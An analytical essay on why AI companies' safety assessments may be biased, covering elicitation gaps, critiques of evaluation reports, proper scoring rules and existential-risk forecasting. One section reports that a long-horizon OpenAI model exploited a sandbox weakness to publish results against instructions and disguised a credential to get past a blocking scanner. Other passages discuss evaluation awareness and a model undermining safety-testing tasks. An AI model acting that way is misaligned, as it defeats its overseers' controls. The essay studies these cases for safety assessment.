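Resignations show that many people inside AI companies care about the risk, which is a good reason to expect some honesty from them. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September. He warned that the companies were racing towards AI that improves itself (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

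But when worried people leave, the group that remains also changes. If five members of a ten-person team put the risk of a disaster at 10% and the other five put it at 1%, their average is 5.5%. If three of the more worried members resign and nobody replaces them, the average drops to about 3.6%. The same kind of selection may have made stock analysts more optimistic. It is unknown whether this has happened on the teams that write safety assessments. Coxon trained models and did not write reports about them, and the effect would also depend on who replaces the people who leave.

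Employers can also affect who stays by dismissing people. Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that the company said they had broken its rules on access to sensitive information. It also reports that Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, argued that the public could not judge the dismissals without knowing what kind of information was involved. A company is entitled to protect trade secrets, but if the information concerned safety, the remaining staff could learn from the dismissals to keep their doubts to themselves. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure.

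### What accuracy earns

An AI company that publishes a wrong safety assessment faces some punishments that a railway planner never did. Once a model is on sale, rivals and independent researchers can test it. If a company reports that its model cannot help with a certain kind of cyberattack, and a researcher gets it to do so within a week, the company's error is public. The Express Tribune also describes how both OpenAI and Anthropic came under scrutiny after safety controls failed or experimental systems behaved unexpectedly. Customers who give an AI agent access to their email or bank accounts have reason to care about such failures.

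Publishing an assessment can also make a company more careful before anyone outside finds a mistake. After Anthropic described its 2025 protections in a public report, it did not forbid employees to weaken them, but Karnofsky often heard colleagues point out that they would have to explain any such change in the next update.

These rewards for accuracy are strongest for statements about what a released model can do, because a single demonstration can refute them. They are weaker for statements about models that a company uses only internally, because outsiders cannot test those models. They are weakest for estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, because later events provide little evidence of whether such an estimate was accurate.

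A mistake is also less embarrassing when others make it too, as was the case for stock analysts. If every AI company relies on the same kind of test and it misses a danger, no company will look worse than its competitors. So the premise that accuracy earns little or no reward is too strong for claims about released models, but roughly right for the estimates that matter most.

### When a warning pays

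Some critics suspect that AI companies want to sound alarming, not reassuring as the argument so far has assumed. The suspicion is reasonable, because a warning that a model is dangerous also implies that it is powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, citing the danger of misuse. Critics suspected a publicity stunt, and OpenAI released the full model that November. Such suspicions persist, and 凤凰网 writes that talk of models so impressive that they feel like a nuclear explosion has become a running joke about OpenAI's launches.

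Warnings can also shape the law in a company's favour. GovAI describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union, and Karnofsky observes that regulators find it much easier to require what developers already do. A company that persuades legislators of the danger and offers its own practices as the solution could end up with rules that cost its competitors more. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties govern all the relevant developers of advanced AI, which could have this effect. But it also asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, which a company trying to drive out small rivals would be unlikely to suggest. Anthropic could still gain an advantage over large rivals that had invested less in safety.

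Outside the companies, groups that study catastrophic risk would struggle to raise money if people thought the risk was negligible. They also tend to attract staff who already believe it is serious, and this can raise their estimates of the risk even if everyone is sincere. But Karnofsky points out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of non-profits that might review its reports, which would give those groups a reason to go easy on Anthropic as well as a reason to take AI risk seriously.

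People who resign with a warning face a similar suspicion. 凤凰网 quotes online commenters who wanted anyone leaving an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they held and how many they had sold. This would be useful to know, but it would not necessarily discredit them. A warning is more credible from someone who still owns shares, because they lose money if it drives down the price. Having already sold lets someone speak without that risk, but does not in itself give them a reason to exaggerate.

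AI companies seem to have a strong incentive to warn about AI when the warning does them little harm. A chief executive can tell an audience that AI in general might be catastrophic, attract attention, and go on selling the product. Declaring a particular model too dangerous to release would harm the company much more. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused alone and tried to raise the alarm, people would think it deluded, while rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. A slowdown binding on all companies would harm each one less. Constantin reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for one and that OpenAI's Sam Altman has backed the plan.

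The two incentives can therefore operate in the same company, and even the same document. A company benefits if readers believe that its model is extremely capable and that its safeguards are extremely good. Analysts at underwriting banks did something comparable with their recommendations and earnings forecasts. Some critics accuse AI companies of hype and others accuse them of complacency, possibly because they are responding to different statements.

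### Can readers correct for it?

Readers of The Weather Channel's forecasts could at least be sure which way they were biased, but readers of a safety assessment often can't. One statement may understate a risk while another overstates it, and the bias may differ between companies, between teams, and between the months before and after an incident.

Suppose a report puts the risk of some disaster at 1%, and a reader thinks the true risk is equally likely to be three times as high (3%) or a third as high (about 0.33%). The average of those two figures is about 1.7%, so a reader who wants to know the expected harm should treat the report's figure as too low, even with no idea whether it overstates or understates the risk. The size of the correction depends on how large the errors might be, and for AI risk there is no table of past forecasts and outcomes to estimate that from.

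A statement that a released model failed a named test deserves more trust than a statement that the overall risk is very low, because a false claim about the test is more likely to be caught. Unwelcome admissions, such as Anthropic's remark that its judgement about Opus 4.6 was becoming more subjective, also deserve extra weight, for the same reason that investors could believe an analyst's bad news more easily than good news. But an admission that a model is frighteningly capable may be an advertisement. Readers therefore cannot fully correct for bias in the estimates, and they are less able to do so than investors were with stock analysts, whose bias was at least fairly well measured.

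### Finding out which pull is stronger

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy allows a rough test of whether the threat of a pause had been pushing its verdicts towards reassurance. If it had, the company should afterwards have become more willing to conclude that a model of a given ability had crossed a threshold, or that the risk was substantial. Companies whose policies did not change at the same time could serve as a comparison. The test would be imperfect because models kept improving and Anthropic also changed some of the definitions, including its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which it revised in May 2026. But if its verdicts on comparable models became no more candid, the claim that penalties had distorted them would look weaker.

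The distribution of results could also help show which way the incentives push. If assessors shade their verdicts to avoid a penalty, an unusual number of models should fall just short of thresholds that carry serious consequences for the company, with no such cluster below thresholds that carry minor ones. If companies instead benefit when their models seem dangerous, the cluster should appear just above the thresholds with minor consequences. Each company releases only a few major models a year, so either pattern would take some time to appear.

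More directly, each assessor could privately record the probability that the model has crossed the threshold before the executives decide, and someone outside the chain of command could keep the answers. If the published verdicts were regularly more reassuring than the private estimates, the approval process would be introducing the bias. If the verdicts matched the estimates but outsiders later found more danger than either had indicated, the assessors would have been sincerely wrong, and removing the penalty for candour would not have helped.

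## What the record of AI evaluation reports shows

An incentive to reassure people does not prove that the reassurances are wrong. Researchers showed that transport cost estimates were too low by comparing 258 of them with the final costs. A similar test for AI needs definite claims about a model that someone can compare with later or independent measurements of the same thing. It has to count the cases where the model turns out to be more dangerous than the company said, less dangerous, or about as dangerous, because counting only the first kind would make any company that ever makes mistakes look biased.

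Fully independent measurements are scarce. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, and METR did twelve of them in partnership with the company that made the model. The other three were of Chinese models. METR takes no payment for these evaluations, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access to their models.

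### Why a test is likelier to miss an ability than to invent one

A model can rarely solve a problem beyond its ability, but it can easily fail one it is able to solve if the tester withholds a useful tool, words the question badly or stops the attempt too soon. Researchers call the effort to get the best performance out of a model "elicitation".

Suppose a skilled user could get a model to solve 60% of a set of tasks. Luck can raise or lower each test result by a few points, but poor elicitation can only lower it. If four teams lose 0, 10, 20 and 30 points to poor elicitation, their average is 45%, and adding forty similar teams would leave the average about the same. The companies know that their tests can understate what a model can do. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) quote OpenAI's acknowledgement in its o3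 report that evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities".

The number of attempts also matters. If a model solves a task with probability *p* each time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The relevant figure depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Someone looking for an input that crashes a program can try ten times and keep whichever one works, so the 65% figure applies. An intruder who is locked out of a network after one wrong move has only a 10% chance.

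Other tests measure how a model chooses to behave rather than what it can do. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, may bias the results. If a model breaks its user's rules in 2% of real tasks but recognises 60% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, the tests will show a rate of 0.8%. Running more of them will make testers more confident in the wrong number. Awareness could also have the opposite effect, if a model treats a scenario as a game and does things it would not do in a real task. But companies mostly train models to behave well in such situations, so the tests are more likely to make a model look too safe than too dangerous.

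Some evaluation errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. The model may have seen the answers in training, or it may cheat. In one hacking test, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model was supposed to retrieve hidden text by breaking into a program, but found it by searching the computer's files instead. More importantly, a test is usually easier than the real task. A model can answer virology questions better than a virologist without giving a beginner the manual skill needed for laboratory work.

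Testers infer what a model can do from its score, then infer from that ability how much harm it could cause in the world. Most errors in the first step make the model look safer than it is, while many in the second make it look more dangerous. It isn't obvious in advance which errors will be larger.

### Three scores that rose

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 post on AI Lab Watch, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argues that companies underestimate their models' capabilities because they elicit them poorly. The post offers three comparisons, which Stein-Perlman acknowledges are cherry-picked.

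| Test and model | Lower score | Higher score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's buffer overflow tests, taken by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo | 5% | 100% | Google researchers added tools, reasoning and repeated attempts |
| Part of RE-Bench, taken by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 0.21 | 0.51 | METR ran the test instead of Anthropic |
| RE-Bench, taken by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 0.15 | 0.73 | Google switched to METR's way of calculating the score |

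In 2024 Meta published a set of hacking tests, found that no language model did well on them, and concluded that the models of the day were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the tests were unrealistically hard. Meta had shown each model the full source code of a program and asked for a single input that would break it, with no room for reasoning. Glazunov and Brand let models reason at length, run code, use a debugger and check whether an answer worked.

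Repeated attempts explain only a small part of the rise. In a rerun of Meta's method, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2% on one attempt and 20% on the best of twenty. With the tools and the reasoning, it scored 71% on one attempt and 100% with ten. A trivial change to the prompt can also affect scores. Google's smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26% with the tools and twenty attempts, and as much as 72% when a sentence in the prompt told it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

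This shows that Meta's evidence was close to worthless for its purpose, but not that Meta's conclusion was wrong. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought models needed substantial progress before they would matter to security researchers' daily work, and Stein-Perlman agrees that Meta's model lacked dangerous hacking abilities. The model whose score rose was OpenAI's, so Meta had not understated its own model's ability in this comparison.

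The better method also had an error. On a harder group of tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 16% in Meta's paper and 76% with tools and twenty attempts. Glazunov and Brand noticed that many of the test programs contained an unintended and much easier way to make them crash. With that removed, the score was 55%.

The second comparison is weaker than it looks. RE-Bench is METR's set of research engineering tasks, each of which takes a human expert several hours. On the part that Anthropic used, a score of 0 matches the solution the model starts with and 1 matches an expert's. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic scored its older model at 0.21 and its newer one at 0.24, although METR had earlier got 0.51 with the older one. In its system card, Anthropic gives the newer model's score as 0.2386, shows the older model's results only in a chart, and warns that differences in infrastructure make the scores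 "not directly comparable" with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that the gap really came from worse elicitation, but allows that there might be a good reason for it.

The Google case suggests another explanation. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025, version of 9 May) gives an average RE-Bench score of 0.73 and states that Google had recalculated the results "using METR’s methodology". According to Stein-Perlman, the earlier score was about 0.15 and counted a single attempt. If a change in the calculation can multiply a score by almost five, it could also account for much of the gap between 0.21 and 0.51. In that case, the comparison is weak evidence of how hard Anthropic tried.

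Stein-Perlman argues that single-attempt scoring is a mistake, because in real research people often get several attempts or can easily pick the best of several outputs. Anthropic once agreed, and had planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, because it thought a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily.

Google's correction put a much higher number in the results table. But the card still states that the model achieves roughly 10–30% of expert performance, which fits the old average, and still cites the model's "poor median performance" on RE-Bench to argue that the model probably cannot speed up AI research very much. That argument may still hold, since a model can do poorly on a typical attempt and well on its best one, but Google did not explain why the conclusion stayed the same.

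The same card uses a more favorable method on a test that customers care about. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of fixing software bugs, Google drew several attempts and let the model choose among them. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) reports that OpenAI also used a favorable method in its launch announcement for GPT-4o. The announcement compared the model's 88.7% on a general knowledge test, obtained with step-by-step reasoning, with rivals' scores obtained without it. Tested the same way as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. This resembles the mixed messages that analysts at underwriting banks gave about a single company.

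However, the resemblance is far from complete. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in ways that tend to raise its scores, which a company seeking low scores would be unlikely to do. For the biological tests, it used a version without safeguards where one was available, gave the model extended time to reason, and picked the best of several sampled answers. In most of the hacking tests, it gave the model thirty attempts.

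### Which result would have changed the verdict?

Stein-Perlman's other criticism is that the reports seldom explain how the scores lead to the conclusion that a model is safe, or which scores would have led to the opposite conclusion. This criticism would hold even if every score were accurate.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which implies that they could not yet do so. But o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests that OpenAI reported, and did well enough on the fourth that OpenAI described it as reaching saturation, the point at which a test is too easy to measure further progress. OpenAI did not say what scores would have led it to conclude that the model could give such help, so readers can't tell whether its conclusion depended on the results.

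Anthropic published more, including numerical thresholds for three of the six biological tests in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card. One of the three shows both the value and the difficulty of publishing thresholds. Participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, either with basic internet resources alone or with the model as well. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, while Anthropic's own employees averaged 27% and 57%. Anthropic put the improvement at about 2.1 times. It had decided that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would mean significant additional risk.

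The control group averaged 27%, so even a perfect score would have been only 3.7 times as high, and no result could have reached the upper threshold. (The next card, for Claude 4, gave thresholds for this kind of experiment that Stein-Perlman called absurd.) Anthropic had also preregistered a second, reachable criterion, an average of 80% in the group with the model. These numbers are specific enough for a reader to check and dispute.

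The same card is vaguer about how Anthropic weighed the test results together. The model scored 69.7% on a long virology exercise, within the 50% to 80% range that Anthropic considered inconclusive. It had already passed the human baseline on a set of virology questions. Anthropic said the questions on a third test, of laboratory knowledge, were too easy to rule anything out. It nevertheless concluded that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold for stronger safeguards, mainly because people in the trials kept making mistakes that would have ruined a real attempt. That reason is sensible, but the card does not state how many of the other results would have had to change before it was no longer enough.

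Stein-Perlman adds that Anthropic used the laboratory test again for Claude 4 without mentioning that it had previously dismissed the test. If so, a reader who saw only the Claude 4 card would have taken the test as stronger evidence than Anthropic had thought it was.

In the companies' defence, the science of these tests is young, and a company that commits to one number may later find that it was badly chosen. Reed and colleagues accept this. Instead of a binding rule, they ask companies to publish, in advance, an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, which the companies would be free to revise. A company that has done this can still change its verdict afterwards, but has to do so in public.

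### What the reports leave out

Reed and colleagues measured how common such omissions are. They used STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, to grade three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the colleagues, McCaslin and Righetti, had helped write the checklist, so they were grading companies by their own standard, but the group sent the grades to the companies' safety teams for objections before finishing.

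Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one of the three reports. No report met any of the other seven, which included an example question from a test, full details of elicitation and a concrete statement of what would falsify the conclusion. The companies may have left out details because they feared helping attackers or giving away commercial secrets. Reed and colleagues suggest showing the sensitive details to an independent third party who can vouch for them.

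Two of their examples show how a missing detail can make a result look less concerning. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with older Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to Google's chart, the new model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the rest. This overstates the case a little, because the experts had answered a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as its predecessor o1, using a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran the harder format that it recommends, in which a model must pick out all the correct answers. There o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, so this is not evidence that OpenAI chose the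 format for its result.

A wider survey found that reports are weakest on the circumstances of the testing. Staufer, Yang and colleagues read 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, some by companies and some by outside testers, for *Audit Cards* (2025). Eighteen discussed limitations, at least briefly. Only seven stated what access and resources the testers had. Three covered how the testers were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and these mostly described people hired to provide human scores for comparison. None stated when the results would go out of date.

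Staufer and colleagues graded disclosure rather than test quality, so a good test could get a low grade. But to guess how far a score understates a model's ability, a reader needs to know how long the testers had and what tools they used. Without that information, the reader can only take the score at face value or add an arbitrary amount to it.

Both studies are already old by the standards of AI, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were getting more detailed. The more recent *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, summarises a comparison of that 2026 card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal tools, large computing budgets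 or settings unavailable to the public. The same was true of much of the industry.

Simula's most serious finding concerns how Anthropic presented a test result. The UK government's AI testing institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test it. Anthropic published this in the card, but in Simula's view it did so quietly and under a reassuring headline. Simula calls this the clearest sign of a model presented as better than the evidence shows. It found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5, and credits Anthropic with giving more information than its competitors about how its models compare and whether test answers had leaked into training.

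Seven times a very low rate can still be low, so the ratio alone does not show whether the headline was misleading. Unlike the problem with the RE-Bench scores, this one did not involve a measurement error. If there was a bias, it came from how the results were summarized, and the summary is the part that busy readers see.

Simula also reports that Anthropic added a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. There may be good security reasons for this. But an independent tester who doesn't know when the safeguard is active could mistake its effect for a limit of the model, and publish an estimate that is too reassuring and favors the company.

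### Failures that the tests had not captured

The clearest recent case of tests making a model look safer than it was comes from OpenAI's own account, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). It describes a model built to work unsupervised for very long periods, which had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave the model to a limited number of staff, monitored what it did, and saw "novel failures" that the company's existing tests had not captured.

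In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal chat, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which asked entrants to post to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox, the closed environment it was running in, should have prevented this. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its results.

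In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner found a login credential in the model's code and blocked it. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces that the program reassembled when it ran, and it told the user in its comments that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs, and built a monitor that tracks the whole course of a task and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

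OpenAI's explanation is that it had designed its tests for models that worked for shorter periods, and a model that stops early never gets as far as looking for a weakness in the sandbox. It doesn't blame evaluation awareness. The tests may have been accurate for older models, but they had gone out of date. As with the reports that Staufer and colleagues read, nobody had written down in advance when that would happen.

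This counts as an error towards reassurance, but its size is hard to determine because OpenAI does not give the failure rate that its earlier tests had implied. To its credit, OpenAI had limited the model's use and was monitoring it, which it would not have done if it had fully trusted its tests. Like the old tests, the new ones deserve some caution, because a test built from a past failure is best at catching that same failure. But OpenAI did find that models that improved on the new tests also behaved more safely in real use.

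Incidents that affect outsiders, such as the breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, can also be used to check earlier safety claims. But they can refute only claims that were specific enough to be proven wrong, and a statement like "we believe the risk is low" is seldom that specific.

### Errors in the cautious direction

Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to switch on stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse is the obvious candidate for an error in the other direction. A few months earlier, in the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had predicted a "substantial probability" that its next model would need them. That forecast was bad news for the company and it came true, but Anthropic itself decided whether the safeguards were needed.

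It is less clear that the decision to apply the safeguards was an error. Anthropic applied them as a safety margin because it no longer had good arguments that the risk was low, not because it had estimated that the risk was high. Proof that the model was harmless would therefore not show that Anthropic had overestimated the risk.

A laboratory trial comes closer to testing the estimates. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

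If models that beat experts on written questions do not help beginners much in the lab, the 2025 test scores exaggerated the danger. This counts against reading the scores as a sign of dangerous ability, as Stein-Perlman did when he thought o3's results seemed to suggest it. It also makes the companies' conclusion that their models had not yet crossed the threshold for dangerous ability look sounder than the reasoning they gave for it. OpenAI's phrase "on the cusp" might even have been too alarming.

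The trial found no significant difference, but it could have missed a modest one. If 10% of people finish the tasks without a model, a trial with two groups of about 76 people would have about an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 28% with the model, but it would miss an increase to 15% about 85% of the time. The trial also tested only novices using mid-2025 models, so it does not show what a trained biologist could do with such a model, or what a novice could do with a current one.

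How researchers analyse a trial can matter as much as its size. In an earlier experiment, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped students and experts to plan a biological attack, and scored them on five stages of the task. Chan reports that the model improved the experts' results at all five stages and the students' at three. OpenAI treated the stages as separate questions and applied a standard correction, so a result had to be less than 1% likely to arise by chance, instead of less than 5%, to count as significant. It reported no significant effect.

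The correction is proper when a researcher asks five unrelated questions and one result might look significant by chance. Chan objects that the only question here was whether the model helped with the whole task, and that adding the stages together gives a significant effect. Chan seems to be right, but the sum only shows that the effect was unlikely to be chance, not that it was large. Chan also notes that misleading claims by AI companies need not be deliberate.

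### How much so few cases can show

The evidence that test scores understate what models can do is fairly good. There is a clear reason to expect it, and scores rose a lot when evaluators elicited capabilities more thoroughly or counted more attempts. But the size of the understatement varies too much, from a few points to nearly the whole score, for readers to apply a standard correction.

There is much less evidence that the verdicts are too reassuring. Meta's verdict was about right even though its tests were bad. Google's verdict may also have been right, even though its score rose almost fivefold. The novice trial mildly supports what companies concluded about biology in 2025. The cases that do suggest too much reassurance are OpenAI's analysis of the GPT-4 trial, the headline that Simula criticises, and the failures of 2026, where a model behaved worse than the company's tests had led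 it to expect. These are a handful of cases from a few companies. Stein-Perlman picked some of them because they were bad, and the companies chose to disclose others.

Even with better sampling by critics, the known errors would lean towards reassurance if outsiders could examine only the models that companies release. This would happen even if the tests had no bias. Suppose companies test 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous, and the tests are wrong 10% of the time in each direction. The tests would pass two dangerous models and fail eight harmless ones. If companies released the models that passed and kept back or locked down the rest, outsiders would eventually find the two reassuring errors. They would not find the eight alarming ones, because nobody would see that those models would have done no harm. Governments have a similar gap in their evidence on railways, since they learn the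 true cost only of those they approve.

This makes it unsafe to infer a bias from the direction of the known errors alone. The reports may still be unreliable, because a model that stays inside a company can be more dangerous than its tests suggested without any outsider finding out. To measure the bias properly, someone would have to retest both released and withheld models with equal effort, before knowing which were which.

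## Scoring rules: paying for accuracy, and where that fails

Few AI safety reports contain a number that could turn out to be wrong, which is one reason their bias is hard to measure. One remedy is to ask for probabilities and reward accurate ones. In the model of the stock analyst, the exaggeration shrank as the penalty for error grew, so a big enough penalty should make almost any bias negligible. Weather services can do this with small penalties because rain is common and they learn the outcome within a day or so. For a rare catastrophe, the penalty would have to be enormous, and nobody could collect it if the catastrophe killed everyone.

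### Two ways to grade a probability

Some natural-looking penalties reward dishonesty. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of rain and pays a fine equal to the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. An honest forecast of 20% brings a fine of 0.8 if it rains and 0.2 if it doesn't, or 0.32 on average. A forecast of 0% brings a fine of 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, or 0.20 on average, so the forecaster does better by denying any chance of rain.

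Squaring the gap solves this. The squared gap is the Brier score, which American weather forecasters already use. If the forecaster believes the probability is *p* and states *r*, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, and (*r* − *p*)² is smallest when *r* equals *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, as it does here.

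The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln(*r*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *r*) if it doesn't, in units called nats. The expected penalty is

−p ln(r) − (1 − p) ln(1 − r)

and its slope as *r* rises is (*r* − *p*) / (*r*(1 − *r*)). This is negative when *r* is below *p* and positive when it is above, so the penalty is again lowest at *r* = *p*. Witkowski et al. (2021) trace proper scoring rules to the 1950s, when meteorologists wanted both to encourage truthful forecasts and to compare forecasters' accuracy.

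### When the forecaster also wants something else

Both proofs assume that the forecaster cares only about the score, but an AI company also wants to sell its model. Suppose it gains *b* for each unit by which it lowers the stated risk, and the Brier penalty has weight *a*. As in the stock analyst's model, the best report misses the honest belief by *b*/(2*a*), but here it falls below it:

r = p − b/(2a)

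With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.02, the company understates any risk of 1% or more by one percentage point. If it believes a risk is 20%, it states 19%, which hardly matters. If it believes the risk is 1% or less, it states zero, so a reader can't tell a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million. A tiny outside reward is enough to cause this, because lowering the stated risk from 1% to zero earns the company 0.0002 and adds an expected penalty of only 0.0001.

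The Brier score barely penalizes understating a small risk, because squaring a small error makes it much smaller. Stating 0.1% when the truth is 1% worsens the expected score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. Suppose the lower figure lets a company launch a month earlier and earn an extra $100 million. To offset that gain, a fine proportional to the score would have to be about $1.2 trillion for a completely wrong forecast.

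Under the logarithmic rule, the same understatement costs

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats

The fine would have to be about $7.1 billion per nat to outweigh the $100 million. If the disaster then happened, a company that had said 0.1% would owe about $49 billion, and a company that had honestly said 1% would owe about $33 billion. These sums are still huge, but some companies could pay them.

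The logarithmic rule does better because it penalizes errors in small probabilities much more heavily. The penalty for a small error is about twice that of the Brier rule when the belief is near 50%, but about 50 times as large when the belief is near 1%. With the same *a* and *b* as before, a company that believed 1% would state 0.98% instead of zero. It would never state zero, because the penalty would be infinite if the event happened.

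The choice of rule can also change which forecaster scores better. Suppose one forecaster correctly assigns 1% to each of 200 independent risks, and another assigns 0.1% to each. There is a 13% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the second forecaster scores better under both the logarithmic and Brier rules. There is a 27% chance that exactly one happens, in which case the logarithmic rule ranks the accurate forecaster first, but the Brier rule still ranks the other one first. So the Brier rule gets the order wrong about 40% of the time, even after 200 forecasts. For comparison, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) suggest that ordinary tournaments need 100 or more questions to give reliable scores.

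Because of this sensitivity, one surprise can decide a forecaster's whole record. If a disaster happens, the logarithmic rule penalises someone who had called it a one-in-a-million risk by 13.8 nats, compared with 6.9 for someone who had said one in a thousand. Their Brier scores would be almost identical, at 1.000 and 0.998. An organiser who caps the logarithmic penalty to keep it affordable can no longer distinguish between probabilities low enough to reach the cap. The logarithmic rule is therefore better for small risks, as long as the forecaster can afford the full penalty.

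### Prizes that go only to the winner

Many forecasting contests give a prize to the best forecaster and nothing to the others, which removes the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates. Marinovic and colleagues explain why, using a model by two of them, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen. A forecaster's expected prize is the chance of winning divided by the number of people who would share the win. The chance of winning is highest at the honest forecast, and a small move away from it barely lowers that chance. But if the move is also away from the consensus, it reduces the number of people who would share the prize. Forecasters therefore exaggerate whatever they know that others don't.

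In that model the exaggerations average out to zero, because forecasters with high private estimates go too high and those with low ones go too low. They may not average out when the forecast is about a rare yes-or-no event. Suppose 50 people all believe that a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and the prize goes to whoever turns out closest. If everyone states 1%, a person who switches to zero wins the whole prize 99% of the time. Once everyone has switched, each person can expect a fiftieth of the prize, or 2%. Someone who went back to a higher number would have only a 1% chance of winning, so everyone stays at zero. With more than 100 entrants, each equal share would be less than 1% of the prize, and somebody would do better by predicting the disaster.

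A contest with many questions weakens this incentive, but luck still matters a lot. Aldous (2021) points out in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* that the winner of a large tournament is less likely to be one of the best forecasters than people tend to assume. Organisers can avoid the problem by paying everyone according to their own score. If there has to be a single prize, they can award it by a lottery in which a better score improves a forecaster's odds. Witkowski et al. designed contests of this kind in which honest forecasting is still the best strategy.

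### Forecasts that nobody can collect on

No prize scheme works for human extinction, because a forecaster can be paid only if humanity survives. The only penalty that matters is therefore the one that applies if humanity survives. Under the Brier rule this is *ar*², where *r* is the reported probability of extinction and *a* is a positive constant. It is lowest at *r* = 0 whatever the forecaster believes, so paying for accuracy would encourage people to deny the risk. Forecasters could still be paid after a smaller catastrophe, but payment for a forecast about 2100 would come too late to influence most people making one now. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock and two co-authors, 2022) therefore argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly.

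The most ambitious attempt to deal with this was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. They forecast dozens of short-range outcomes as well as the risks to humanity by 2100, and tried to persuade each other in four stages. Since nobody could score the long-range answers, the organisers experimented with bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and accurately predicting what other participants would say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives these median estimates, where a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

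| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. Some participants later blamed the format, which relied on written comments among mostly anonymous teammates who might take a week to reply.

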